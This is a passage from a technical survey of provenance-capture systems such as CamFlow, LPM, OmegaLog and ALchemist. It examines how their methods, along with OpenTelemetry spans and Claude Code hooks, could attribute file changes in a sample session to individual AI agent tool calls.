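When a program that uses IPAPI starts, the library creates objects describing the process, its parent, its command-line arguments and its environment, with very little help from the developer. The developer still has to disclose how data moves through the program.

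As a demonstration, Carata and colleagues simulated a group of sensors, some of them faulty, and piped the readings through a filter into a plotting program. They could trace an implausible value on the plot back to the sensor that produced it, even though the values never passed through a file. All the programs in the pipeline and the shell that started them used IPAPI.

This level of detail would be useful for config.yaml, where call A and process 4121 may have written different lines. However, `map` identifies text by its start and end positions, so if a program that doesn't use IPAPI inserts a line at the top of the file, the recorded positions will point to the wrong text.

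Gehani and Tariq (2012) designed SPADE to work across several machines. It doesn't require a library, and components called reporters supply its records. SPADE's *Collecting provenance* describes one reporter that creates a named pipe, a special file that passes text from one program to another. A program or a person at a keyboard can write records to the pipe in a simple language. An agent framework could therefore disclose its tool calls with a few lines of code, although these records would travel separately from its file edits.

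SPADE can get the system calls from another reporter, which reads the Linux audit log. But according to SPADE's *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit*, this reporter excludes the activity of the user account that runs SPADE. A developer who runs SPADE and an agent from the same account would get the agent's disclosed tool calls without the system calls they are supposed to explain.

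### Disclosure alongside kernel records

CamFlow and Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) brought disclosure back to systems that also observe the kernel.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program can attach its own records to a file in CamFlow's graph. The program identifies the file by its file descriptor, the number it uses to refer to an open file. It writes the record to a pseudofile, which looks like a file but passes its input to code in the kernel. CamFlow attaches the record to a particular version of the file.

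In CamFlow, unlike in PASSv2, a program saves its data with an ordinary `write` and discloses the provenance separately. If another process changes the file between the two steps, the record may attach to the wrong version. In the example session, the framework would have had about 0.1 seconds to disclose call A before process 4121 rewrote config.yaml. The program must also avoid cycles among its own objects, a task that PASSv2's analyzer handled.

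CamFlow has a simpler option for programs that already keep a log. For example, an administrator can change one line of the Apache web server's configuration to send its error log to another pseudofile. CamFlow then creates an object for each log entry and attaches it to the version of the process that wrote it. An agent framework could send its tool-call log there too. The entry for call A would appear on process 4100 just before the write to config.yaml. But if the framework were making several edits at once, the entries alone wouldn't show which edit belonged to which call.

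Linux's audit system has a similar built-in channel. A program can send a text message to the kernel through netlink, a type of socket, and the kernel adds the sender's process and user IDs before passing the message to the audit log. Login programs use this to record successful and failed logins. A framework could record the start and end of each tool call in the same log as the system calls, without installing a provenance collector. But the kernel treats the message as plain text and doesn't connect it to a file, so someone would still have to work out which system calls belonged to the tool call.

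CamFlow's disclosure interface and the audit log require the Linux privilege `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE`, which programs started by ordinary users normally lack. A framework running in a developer's account would need this privilege or would have to send its messages through a helper program that had it. The kernel would identify the helper as the sender of those messages, so the helper would have to keep track of which framework each one came from.

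*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) introduced LPM. LPM collects system events in the kernel but accepts disclosures through a separate program called the recorder. Applications connect to the recorder through a UNIX domain socket, which links programs on the same machine.

The researchers tested this with ImageMagick, a set of image-processing tools, one of which can convert a.png and b.png to JPEG files in a single run. In the kernel's records, each output appears to depend on both inputs. A modified version of the tool sends a message linking each input to its own output, and the recorder adds these links to the graph. An agent framework that edits several files inside one process could use similar messages to separate its tool calls.

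| Interface | Channel | How the collector identifies the sender | Are data and provenance sent together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAPI, including StarFlow | Calls to PASSv2's kernel code | From the calling process | Yes |
| CPL | Library connected to a database | From details the library collects inside the program | No |
| IPAPI | Library with its own repositories | From a process object the library creates | No, but it stores them side by side |
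| SPADE's named pipe | Text written to the pipe | A named pipe doesn't identify the writer | No |
| CamFlow | Pseudofile | From the process that writes to the pseudofile | No |
| LPM | UNIX domain socket | From the socket's process ID, followed by a check of the program | No |
| Linux audit messages | Netlink socket | From the process ID the kernel adds | No |

### Which interfaces are still maintained

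Two of CamFlow's developers had worked on PASS and LPM and struggled to keep them compatible with new versions of Linux. Moving to the second version of PASS took more than two years, and the team estimated that about a third of the effort went into changing kernel versions. By 2017, nobody had moved PASSv2 or LPM to a newer kernel, and Pasquier and colleagues reported that the systems' developers had declared the code unmaintainable.

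CamFlow uses Linux's existing security hooks, so it needs fewer kernel changes than PASS or LPM. Pasquier and colleagues counted 87 modified kernel files for PASS, 74 for LPM and 9 for CamFlow. The largest upgrade they measured, from Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9, required changes to 17 lines of CamFlow's code.

That was good evidence of maintainability in 2017, but it doesn't show that anyone maintains CamFlow now. The project's page, End-To-End-Provenance, lists publications up to 2022 and doesn't promise support. SPADE's code and documentation are on GitHub, but that doesn't show that it works on a current kernel. CPL looks inactive, since *ProvTools / prov-cpl*, an undated Ecosyste.ms record of its code repository, lists the last code update as more than four years old. Carata and colleagues released IPAPI as open-source software in 2013, but it was a research prototype, and there is little reason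 to expect it to work without repairs. The audit messages are the least expressive option, but they are the safest choice for maintenance because only they are part of the standard Linux kernel.

### The sender of a record and its truth

Once programs can add records to a shared graph, some of those records will be wrong. Angelino and colleagues worried about "provenance spam", meaning records that are meaningless or deliberately deceptive. They proposed labeling the source of each disclosed record with the operating system's process identities. PASSv2 would add an edge between the record and the process that sent it, so a reader could distinguish records disclosed by a program from those collected by the kernel.

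CPL also labels its records with the user's name, the program, its arguments, the time and the machine's network address. These labels are useful for debugging, but the library collects this information from inside the program it describes, so if that program is faulty or compromised, both the label and the record may be wrong.

A kernel-supplied process ID is stronger evidence of who sent a record, but it doesn't make the record true. If an agent framework edits two files at once and a bug swaps the call IDs when it discloses the edits, the graph will attribute each edit to the wrong tool call. This happens even though the kernel correctly identifies the framework as the sender and the system-call records confirm that it wrote both files.

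Carata and colleagues suggested comparing disclosed provenance with observed provenance to catch false records. This would help if a framework reported writing a file it never opened. It wouldn't detect the swapped IDs, because the kernel has no independent record of which tool call caused which write.

The survey by Inam and colleagues describes a similar trade-off. It rates systems that use the kernel's security hooks as complete and tamperproof, but scores them low on insight into what programs are doing. Application-level systems get the opposite ratings.

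### What attestation proves

LPM's designers assumed that an attacker might already have remote access to the machine and try to insert false provenance. They trusted the kernel, the recorder and the storage system, but not the applications disclosing provenance. LPM therefore requires attested disclosure, meaning that the recorder must check an application before adding its records to the trusted graph.

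The check uses the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux that identifies programs by their contents:

1. Before a program runs, IMA computes a cryptographic hash of its file. The hash acts as a fingerprint, since changing the file changes the hash.
2. IMA adds the hash to a list in kernel memory and updates a value in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can be used to check the list.
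3. When the program connects to the recorder, the recorder gets its process ID from the socket and uses Linux's `/proc` directory to find the program's file.
4. The recorder looks up the file's hash and accepts the disclosure only if it matches a known-good hash.

A match proves that the program had the approved code when it was loaded. Bates and colleagues argue that this is enough if the program is known to be correct, for example through formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. They acknowledge that the match doesn't protect against forged provenance if the program is compromised after it starts.

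For most software, "known-good" is a much weaker claim than "proven correct". An administrator may approve a program because it came from the official download page, and the approved version may still contain the bug that swaps call IDs. Attestation would then confirm that the framework was running the approved code, but it would not detect the bug.

Attestation doesn't ensure completeness either. LPM's kernel component blocks an operation if it can't record the operation's provenance, but it has no similar rule for tool calls. If a framework edits a file without disclosing the tool call, the recorder has no message to check, and the graph will contain the edit with no tool call attached.

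### Attesting an agent framework

ImageMagick's conversion tool is a good candidate for attestation because its behaviour depends mostly on its code, its arguments and the files it reads. Someone who has reviewed the code can predict fairly well what the tool will do and what its provenance messages will mean.

An agent framework is less predictable. The same code, with the same hash, can fix a spelling mistake or delete a database, depending on what the model outputs. The hash also doesn't cover the user's prompt, the results of earlier tool calls or a model running on a remote server. Attesting the framework therefore gives very little evidence about whether its next action will be safe or sensible.

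Suppose the framework's ordinary code assigns the call IDs, runs the tools and sends the disclosures, while the model supplies only the tool names and arguments. A reviewer can then check that code without predicting what the model will request. If the code is correct and nobody has compromised the running framework, an attested record is good evidence that the model requested a particular call and that the framework ran it.

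Text written by the model needs more caution. If a record includes the model's explanation for editing config.yaml, attestation can provide evidence that the framework copied the explanation accurately, but not that the explanation is true.

LPM's check would also need changes for many frameworks. When a framework is written in Python, the program file that `/proc` identifies is normally the Python interpreter, which has the same hash whatever script it runs. A useful check would have to include the framework's source files, its libraries, and any extensions it loads later. Each update would change some of these hashes, so someone would have to keep the approved list current.

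Scripts that the model writes during a session are even harder, because nobody can approve their hashes in advance. The recorder could reject their disclosures and rely on the kernel's record of what they did. The framework could still disclose that it started such a script for call B, but it couldn't attest to what the script did.

For call D, attesting the framework would only provide evidence that it sent a commit request. To attest a record linking the .git/index write to that call, the recorder would also have to check the tool server's code.

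## Joining existing application logs to system records

All the interfaces described so far require developers to add code that discloses provenance. But many programs already record part of what they do in their log files. *OmegaLog* (2020), by Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, uses these log messages in place of disclosure calls. It joins a program's log to the Linux audit log without changing the program.

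The log messages contain details that the kernel doesn't record, such as the text of a database query. They also show where one piece of work ends and the next begins, so OmegaLog can split a long-running process into units, such as one per web request. An output then depends only on the earlier inputs in its own unit, which reduces dependency explosion. Hassan and colleagues call the result a universal provenance graph, a layered graph in which log messages are attached to the unit that wrote them.

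BEEP, an earlier tool, also split processes into units, but it had to modify the program and watch it during training runs.

### Which programs log enough

OmegaLog requires a program to log at least one message on each pass through its event-handling loop, the code that repeatedly waits for a request and handles it. To check how common this is, Hassan and colleagues examined the source code and manuals of 79 long-running Linux applications. They looked for messages at the INFO level, meant for general information, and at the more detailed DEBUG level.

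| Messages inside the event-handling loop | Applications |
|---|---|
| At both INFO and DEBUG level | 39 |
| At INFO level only | 8 |
| At DEBUG level only | 17 |
| No useful messages | 15 |

Sixty-four of the 79 programs logged enough, but 17 of those did so only if an administrator had turned on DEBUG logging before the incident. Twelve of the 15 programs that failed were among the 17 graphical ones. For example, none of the four PDF readers logged the opening of a PDF.

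### How OmegaLog reads a program's log

OmegaLog first uses static analysis to examine the compiled program without running it. It identifies functions that write log messages by checking whether they use common logging routines or write to the `/var/log` directory. Wherever the program calls one of these functions, OmegaLog recovers the message template. One template in OpenSSH is `PAM: password from user %.12s accepted`, where `%.12s` stands for a username. OmegaLog replaces this placeholder with a pattern that matches any text.

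To recover the templates, OmegaLog uses symbolic execution, which calculates the values a piece of code can produce. Applying it to the whole OpenSSH server used up 64 GB of memory and gave no conclusive result after several hours. Programmers usually write the template right beside the logging call, so OmegaLog first analyses the block of code that contains the call and moves back to earlier blocks only if the template isn't there.

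It then works out the possible orders of the messages. The paper's example is a server that logs "Server started", "Accepted Connection", "Closed Connection" and "Server stopped". The server logs the two connection messages inside a loop, so "Accepted Connection" can follow "Closed Connection", and each pass through the loop is one unit.

Splitting the process at every message would sometimes put a system call in the wrong unit. The database Redis writes one message just after it accepts a connection and another when the connection closes. A unit that began at the first message would leave out the system call that accepted the connection. OmegaLog splits Redis only at the closing message, because no system calls follow that message in the loop.

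While the program runs, a kernel module intercepts every `write` on the machine and picks out the log messages. It adds the process ID, thread ID and time to each message, and puts the message in the audit log among the system calls. (A thread is one of several sequences of work inside a process.) If a program logs through the rsyslog service, the process that writes the message is rsyslog, not the program, so OmegaLog takes the original process ID from the message.

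OmegaLog next uses the templates when somebody investigates an incident. Its parser reads the combined log and matches each message to a template, choosing the one with the most fixed words if several fit. It also checks that the message can follow the previous one. If it can't, the parser searches further along the possible paths, in case a message is missing, and then looks for the start of a new pass through the loop. When the parser reaches the end of a unit, it adds the unit's system calls to the graph, with a vertex for the unit's log messages.

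### Two requests to NGINX

Hassan and colleagues illustrate the problem with NGINX, a web server that answers two requests:

| Record | NGINX's system call | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a request from 10.0.0.1 | index.html |
| 2 | Reads index.html | index.html |
| 3 | Sends a reply to 10.0.0.1 | index.html |
| 4 | Writes a line to access.log | index.html |
| 5 | Reads a request from 10.0.8.1 | form.html |
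| 6 | Reads form.html | form.html |
| 7 | Sends a reply to 10.0.8.1 | form.html |
| 8 | Writes a line to access.log | form.html |

Without units, the graph has one NGINX node connected to both addresses and both pages. A query about the reply to 10.0.8.1 therefore returns index.html as well as form.html. OmegaLog ends a unit at each write to access.log, which separates the two requests. It also attaches each log line to its unit, so an investigator can see which browser made each request.

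The position of the log write among the system calls identifies the right request. Matching the logs by time would not have worked here, because the two log lines have the same timestamp, to the second, and neither includes the client's address.

The same method can follow a request through several programs. In another of the paper's examples, an attacker steals passwords from a shopping website. The administrator finds the malicious query in the log of the PostgreSQL database, but searching the Apache web server's log for the same text returns nothing, because the attacker sent it in the body of the request, which Apache didn't log. OmegaLog splits PostgreSQL, Apache and the load balancer in front of them into units, so the administrator can trace the query back through one unit of each program to the attacker's address.

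### What the OmegaLog team measured

Hassan and colleagues tested the static analysis on 18 applications. Recovering the templates took between 12 seconds and about 65 minutes, and PostgreSQL took the longest. OmegaLog recovered at least 95% of the templates in 12 of the applications, including all 925 in NGINX, but only 31% in the download tool wget. wget passes its messages through a translation library that the analysis couldn't handle. With those calls removed, OmegaLog recovered 98% of wget's templates.

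The paper and the slides that Hassan and colleagues presented at the conference give an average slowdown of 4% while programs run, but the abstract on the conference website gives 12%. The abstract spells the tool's name differently, so it may describe an earlier version. The paper's baseline was a machine that already had the Linux audit log and the application's own logging turned on, so the 4% doesn't include the slowdown from either. The audit rules covered opening, renaming and deleting files but not `read` or `write`, which would have produced many more records.

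The paper has no figures for how often OmegaLog puts a system call in the wrong unit. The researchers argue that their design preserves correct dependencies, and they checked the graphs by hand for a few staged attacks.

OmegaLog's developers also list several cases it can't handle. If a program logs nothing useful, all of its work stays in one unit. If an attacker takes control of a running program, its log messages may be false, and so may the units based on them. A team that included three of OmegaLog's four developers later found that attackers can falsify units in this way (Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, 2021, *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks*).

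The most important limitation for agents is asynchronous input and output. An asynchronous program works on other tasks while one waits for a reply. If NGINX had read the request from 10.0.8.1 before logging the one from 10.0.0.1, a split at the log write would have put parts of both requests in one unit.

### How ALchemist separates overlapping tasks

*ALchemist* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for programs that switch between tasks. Like OmegaLog, the tool combines existing application logs with the audit log. But it looks for IDs, file names and network addresses that log entries share, whereas OmegaLog works out which messages can follow each other.

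ALchemist first converts both logs to a common format with 20 fields, including the time, process ID, file, network address and type of action. Two more fields record the unit and the transaction. In Firefox, a unit is a browser tab, and a transaction is a small part of the tab's work, such as downloading a script. Many fields are empty at first because the original log entry didn't contain the information.

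To fill in the missing units, ALchemist uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from existing ones. A simplified version of its rule for matching records of file access looks like this:

```
match(app, audit) :-
    app.pid = audit.pid,
    app.file = audit.file,
    same_type(app.action, audit.action),
    same_time(app.time, audit.time)
```

It means that an application log entry matches an audit record if both have the same process ID and file, describe the same type of action, and have nearly the same time. A similar rule uses network addresses and ports instead of files. Other rules then assign the records to units:

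- Log entries with the same tab ID or the same transaction ID belong to the same unit.
- If one transaction starts another, both belong to the same unit.
- Audit records belong to the same unit if their matching log entries do.
- An audit record with no matching log entry joins the unit of the record before it. Yu and colleagues call this forward attribution.

In their Firefox example, a user opens a news page in tab A and then clicks a link that opens tab B. Meanwhile, a script that tab A requested is still downloading. The same Firefox thread downloads the script for tab A and an image for tab B, so the thread ID can't separate them. The log contains these entries about the script:

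| Transaction | Action | Started by | Tab recorded in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the address of a.com | Not recorded | None |
| 2 | Requests the script from a.com | 1 | A |
| 4 | Saves the script in the cache | 2 | None |
| 5 | Compiles and runs the script | 4 | None |
| 6 | Reads secret.txt | 5 | None |

Only transaction 2 has a tab ID, but each later transaction has a record of what started it. ALchemist follows these records back to transaction 2 and assigns all five transactions to tab A. It then matches transaction 6 to the kernel's record of opening secret.txt. This lets it attribute the file access to tab A, even though the user was looking at tab B when it happened.

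Log entries can also distinguish accesses to different items in the same file. The email program Thunderbird stores all of a mailbox's messages in a single file, so the kernel records every access to a message as an access to INBOX. Thunderbird's own log includes message IDs, which ALchemist uses to link the writing of an email only to later reads of that email.

Applying the rules to everything on a machine takes too long, so ALchemist starts with the process involved in the suspicious event and adds only the processes it depends on. The analyses of all 14 attacks finished in under 100 seconds with this restriction, but 8 ran out of memory or reached a ten-hour limit without it.

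### How well ALchemist worked

To measure how accurately ALchemist assigns events to units, Yu and colleagues first ran each program's tasks separately, so that they knew which events belonged to which task. Then they ran the tasks at the same time. For Firefox, they opened local copies of ten websites in ten tabs. They also reimplemented OmegaLog from its paper because they couldn't get the original code.

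In the results below, precision is the share of a tool's attributions (ALchemist's or OmegaLog's) that were correct, and recall is the share of all correct attributions that the tool found.

| Program | ALchemist precision | ALchemist recall | OmegaLog precision | OmegaLog recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 99.7% | 96.8% | Not supported | Not supported |
| Chromium | 99.8% | 96.2% | Not supported | Not supported |
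| LibreOffice | 99.8% | 97.7% | Not supported | Not supported |
| OpenOffice | 99.6% | 99.5% | Not supported | Not supported |
| Foxit | 99.3% | 98.0% | Not supported | Not supported |
| Transmission | 98.9% | 97.6% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| Vim | 100% | 100% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Seven servers, including NGINX | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The abstract mentions 15 applications, but the results cover these 14. Both tools were perfect on the servers, so ALchemist's advantage comes from desktop programs. Its 99.7% precision for Firefox still left about 16,900 events in the wrong unit. For example, Firefox regularly saves a backup of the user's session. These saves belong to the browser as a whole, but ALchemist attributed them to whichever tab fit its rules.

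The team also reproduced 14 attacks on machines in ordinary use. ALchemist identified every unit that was part of an attack and included no unrelated units. For individual audit records, its average precision was 92.8% and its average recall was 99.6%. OmegaLog could handle only eight of the attacks, on which it had 90.7% precision and 99.4% recall. ALchemist averaged 95.3% precision and 100% recall on the same eight. Some of ALchemist's errors came from forward attribution, which put records with no matching log entry in the wrong unit.

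The comparison favours ALchemist, but it isn't independent. Yu and colleagues adjusted their version of OmegaLog until its results were similar to the published ones, and the OmegaLog paper has no precision or recall figures to check it against.

ALchemist slowed programs by an average of 1.1% and added 6.8% to the size of the logs, both on top of the audit log. Writing parsers may be the larger burden. Firefox's log alone needed 719 search patterns. Its format was fairly stable, though. Between version 42 in 2015 and version 60 in 2018, the team had to change 52 patterns and found 28 new types of message.

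### Agent logs already contain call IDs

Neither team tested an AI agent framework, so the claims about agents below are analysis, except where a source reports measured results.

OmegaLog's static analysis only works on programs compiled from C or C++, so it can't analyse frameworks written in Python or JavaScript. Recovering templates matters less for these frameworks because they often write structured logs with labelled fields. For example, *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents that optimise programs for graphics chips, used Claude Code session transcripts, in which entries of the type "tool use" identify the tool calls.

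They also used each call's ID to remove duplicates, since a call could appear again when Claude Code summarised a long conversation. Without the IDs, a parser could count one call twice and give the graph two possible causes for the same file change. Calls made by subagents, which the main agent starts, were in separate transcripts, so a parser has to collect those too.

Each log format still needs its own parser. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) sampled 559 coding sessions in four incompatible formats and needed a parser for each. Some agents edited files through shell commands, so the file's path appeared only in the command text. If the researchers hadn't parsed that text, they would have found no documentation work for one family of agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls the lack of a shared format a central open problem.

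ALchemist's design suits this situation because each format needs its own parser but all can share the same rules. These parsers would probably need more maintenance than the one for Firefox, because *Soei* found that agents' session logs change format without notice.

ALchemist's matching rule needs a process ID in both logs, but as Wong and Chen point out, a tool-call ID isn't a process ID. If OmegaLog's kernel module monitored the framework's session log, it could add the framework's process ID to each entry as the framework wrote it, but not the IDs of the processes the framework's tools started.

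A session ID is easier to add but less useful. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran each agent session in its own container and gave the system-call trace and the agent's transcript a shared session ID. The ID links a file change to the right session but doesn't identify which of the session's tool calls caused it.

### Log joining in the four-call session

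Agent frameworks often use asynchronous code because they spend much of their time waiting for models and tools. In the four-call session, calls A and B overlap. If the framework logs the start and end of each call, the order is A starts, B starts, A ends, B ends. The framework's write to config.yaml comes after B starts and before A ends. A parser that closes A's unit as soon as B starts would wrongly attribute the write to B. The call IDs match each end to its start, but they don't identify which of the two open calls wrote the file.

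ALchemist's matching rule could distinguish the two writes to config.yaml, both of which the simple join by file name attributed to call A. The log entry for call A names config.yaml, and the kernel's record of one write has the same file and the framework's process ID, 4100. The times are 0.2 seconds apart, so the rule would have to allow at least that much difference. The other write came from process 4121, so the rule would not match it to call A.

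Call B is harder to link because its log entry contains the command `make test` but no file or network address for the rules to match. ALchemist would therefore have to use forward attribution to place the kernel's record of the fork that created the shell. If the previous record was call A opening config.yaml, ALchemist would put the fork in A's unit, and the graph would attribute everything the tests did to call A.

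If the fork is in B's unit instead, both file changes can be attributed to B through the process tree. Process 4121 rewrote config.yaml and process 4130 deleted cache.db, and both descend from the shell that B started. The deletion is attributed to B even though it happened seven seconds after B ended, while call C was open. One misplaced fork can therefore affect the graph much more than one misplaced write, and an average precision figure doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

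If the tool server logs each request, its log could divide the server's work into units, as Apache's log did in the shopping website example. The write to .git/index would then belong to one of these units. Connecting that unit to call D would still require something that the framework and the server share, such as a request ID in both logs or a separate network connection for each call. If they exchange all their messages over one pipe, the pipe connects the framework to every unit in the server, so it can't identify which unit belongs to call D.

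Both methods also assume that a program writes each log entry at about the time it does the work. But a framework might log a tool call only once, when the model requests it, and then wait ten minutes for the user's approval. By the time the tool changes a file, the log entry may be too old to match the kernel's record, and other calls may have started and finished in between.

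## The events an agent framework can emit

A framework could emit a separate event at each stage of a tool call, because its own code receives the model's response, asks for approval, runs the tool and collects the result. These events are disclosed provenance, and it's easy to infer more from them than they support.

| Event | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session started | The framework began or resumed a session with this ID | Which processes will do the session's work |
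| User instruction received | This text entered the session as a prompt | Whether a person typed it |
| Model response received | The model returned this text and these requests | Why the model chose them |
| Plan step recorded | The model or the framework wrote down this step | Whether any later call carries it out |
| Tool call requested | The model asked for this tool with these arguments | Whether the tool ran |
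| Tool call approved | A person, a rule or another program allowed the call | Whether anybody foresaw its effects |
| Tool call started | The framework handed the arguments to the tool | What the tool did with them |
| Tool call finished | The tool returned a result or an error | Whether everything it started has stopped |
| Sub-agent started | One agent delegated work to another | Whether the sub-agent has its own process |

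The "finished" event is probably the easiest to misread. It would be accurate for call B, even though a process the call left running later deleted cache.db. A tool can also change ten files and then fail on the eleventh, so an error doesn't mean that nothing happened.

A requested tool call may never run, for example because the user refuses it. No kernel records then belong to that call, and a join that looks for them may attribute another call's effects to it. Kernel records may also fail to show delegation, since a sub-agent can share a process with its parent, as Wong and Chen point out.

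### OpenTelemetry's tool spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their operations. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation and has a start time, an end time, an ID and usually the ID of a parent span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span named `execute_tool` for running a tool. The span has a field for the call ID, but the conventions only recommend filling it in "if available", so a framework can omit the ID and still comply. The arguments and the result are opt-in, so a framework that follows the defaults might report that call B used the shell tool from 10.10 to 18.00 without mentioning `make test`.

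The call ID can also appear in the chat history, in both the model's request and the tool's response. This would link a model response to the tool call it led to, but the chat history is opt-in too. In the sample history in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the ID in the tool's response starts with a space, presumably a typo, so an exact string comparison would fail to match the two IDs.

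An `invoke_agent` span records delegation and has fields for the agent and conversation IDs. Its type can be "client", for agents that usually run in a different process from the caller, or "internal", for agents in the same process. As of April 2026, the conventions allowed but didn't require "internal" for a shared process, so a "client" span was weak evidence of a separate process. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks changes to the conventions, reports that release 1.41 splits `invoke_agent` into client and internal versions, which may make the distinction more reliable.

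Many tracing systems keep only a sample of their spans, which is fine for measuring how long requests take. A provenance graph needs sampling turned off, because a missing `execute_tool` span removes the only record of a possible cause. Span timestamps also cause problems because they use wall-clock time, which can jump when the computer corrects its clock.

The conventions are still changing. All the spans above have the status "Development", and every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the AI conventions. The changes included renaming the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advised existing software that used version 1.36 or earlier not to switch its default output yet, so two frameworks on the same machine can use different names for the same thing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June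 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. A collector should probably store the version of the conventions with each event.

### Hooks and telemetry in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a user's own program at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* calls these programs hooks. They cover more stages than OpenTelemetry's spans, but not all of them:

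| Event | OpenTelemetry | Claude Code hook |
|---|---|---|
| Session started | Conversation ID on other spans | `SessionStart` |
| User instruction received | Input messages, opt-in | `UserPromptSubmit` |
| Model response received | A span for the model call, with opt-in text | `Stop`, when the model finishes responding |
| Plan step recorded | No operation for it as of April 2026 | `TaskCreated` is the closest |
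| Tool call requested | Output messages, opt-in | `PreToolUse` |
| Tool call approved | No operation for it as of April 2026 | `PermissionRequest` and `PermissionDenied`, but no hook for a granted request |
| Tool call started | Start of `execute_tool` | None |
| Tool call finished | End of `execute_tool` | `PostToolUse` or `PostToolUseFailure` |
| Sub-agent started | Start of `invoke_agent` | `SubagentStart` |

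Event names can be misleading. `UserPromptSubmit` also fires when Claude Code starts a turn on its own, so it isn't proof that a user submitted anything. `PreToolUse` fires before the permission check, so a log built from this hook will include calls that the user then refused and may record other calls as starting too early.

A `PreToolUse` hook receives the session ID, the working directory, the tool's name and arguments, and the call ID. The working directory helps resolve relative paths such as "config.yaml", which models often give. According to Agent Tracer's third-party *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*, `PostToolUse` provides the call ID again and the tool's response. When a sub-agent makes the call, the input also includes the sub-agent's ID. None of these fields identifies a process.

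A hook that runs as a shell command could add some of the missing information, because it runs on the same machine as Claude Code and can read the system clock. But it can't report that call B's shell is process 4120, because the shell doesn't exist yet when `PreToolUse` fires and has normally exited by the time `PostToolUse` does. Command hooks also add their own processes to the system-call graph. With one hook before each call and one after it, a session with 300 tool calls gains at least 600 processes unrelated to the user's task.

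Claude Code can also export telemetry in OpenTelemetry's format. *Claude Code*, a guide by the monitoring company Last9, explains that all log events from one user interaction share a prompt ID. Claude Code's `claude_code.tool.execution` span wraps the running of a command and should start much closer to the real start of call B than when the `PreToolUse` hook fires.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the traces that contain these spans as a beta feature. An empty log is poor evidence that an agent did nothing. By default, Claude Code sends log events in batches every five seconds, so a crash could lose the most recent ones. A developer can also switch off an exporter unless an administrator has locked the setting.

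Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, exports an event for each decision to allow or deny a tool call. According to Anthropic, the event includes the source of the decision, the permission mode and, in some cases, the result of an automatic classifier. This would help with call D, the commit that nobody remembers approving, because a rule or a classifier may have allowed it without anyone's approval.

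Wong and Chen wrote integrations for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google Antigravity, Cursor and OpenCode, and found that the agents expose different subsets of the evidence. Software that relies on a particular Claude Code hook may need a different approach for Codex, which may not have an equivalent.

### Trace context and tool servers

Call D involves two programs, the framework and the tool server. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39, and both programs can emit spans for the same request. To put the two spans in one trace, the framework has to send its trace context to the server. This context consists of the trace's ID and the current span's ID. Wong and Chen mention that an MCP integration in W&B Weave, another tracing product, can show the client's and the server's operations separately but can't connect them without this context.

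Claude Code has an option to pass trace context to shell commands in an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. According to Anthropic, if `make test` ran a program that emitted its own spans, those spans would appear under the span for call B. This doesn't work for the tool server in the example, because a process receives its environment when it starts, and process 3900 started before the session. Even a server that the framework had launched would get only one value for all its calls, so each MCP request has to include the context.

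The chain can also break between agents. Interactive Claude Code sessions ignore a `TRACEPARENT` that another program gives them, while sessions started through Anthropic's developer kit or in non-interactive mode use it. If one agent opens an interactive Claude Code session to do part of its work, the two agents' spans end up in separate traces.

Even an unbroken trace would only connect the server's "commit" operation to call D, not to the kernel's record of the write to .git/index.

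### A minimal record for the join

The framework could make the join much easier by recording a few more fields when it starts a tool. In the example below, which shows the record for the start of call B, the session began 86,400 seconds after the computer booted, and the model requested A and B in the same response.

| Field | Value for call B | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | B | Connects the start to the request, approval and finish |
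| Parent ID | response-7 | Identifies the model response that requested the call |
| Process ID and process start time | 4120, started at 86,410.10 | Identifies the shell, even if Linux later reuses its PID |
| Control group or thread | Control group `/agent/call-B` | Separates the call's work from other work |
| Monotonic clock reading | 86,410.104 | Puts the event in order with the kernel's records |
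| Boot ID | `7c1e…` | Identifies the boot to which the PID and clock reading belong |
| Hash of the arguments | SHA-256 of `{"command":"make test"}` | Identifies the exact request without storing its text |

The process ID has to be the shell's, because the framework's is 4100 for calls A, B and C alike. Only the framework is well placed to report it, since it receives the PID when it forks the shell. Linux reuses PIDs, so an hour later the shell's PID, 4120, could belong to a text editor. The start time distinguishes the two processes, and the framework should read it from `/proc/4120/stat` while the shell is still running.

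A containerized process can have one PID inside its container and another on the host. If the framework reports the container PID and the collector records the host PID, the join will fail or, worse, match the wrong process, so one of them has to translate the PID.

The thread ID can help with a tool that runs inside the framework, such as the editor in call A, but only if each call has its own thread.

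A control group, which is a set of processes that Linux manages together, works better for call B. New processes start in their parent's group. If the framework gave call B its own group, process 4130 would normally still be in that group when it deleted cache.db, even though the call had finished and the shell had exited.

The clock reading comes from a monotonic clock, which never moves backward. Call A lasted 0.4 seconds, so a half-second correction to the wall clock could make its write to config.yaml appear to fall outside the call. The framework and the collector also have to read the same monotonic clock. Linux has one that stops while the computer sleeps and another that keeps counting, so the two differ by an hour on a laptop that has slept for an hour.

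Monotonic clocks and PIDs start over when a computer restarts, so two different boots can each have a process 4120 at 86,410 seconds. Linux generates a random boot ID each time it starts, which lets a collector distinguish records from different boots and different computers.

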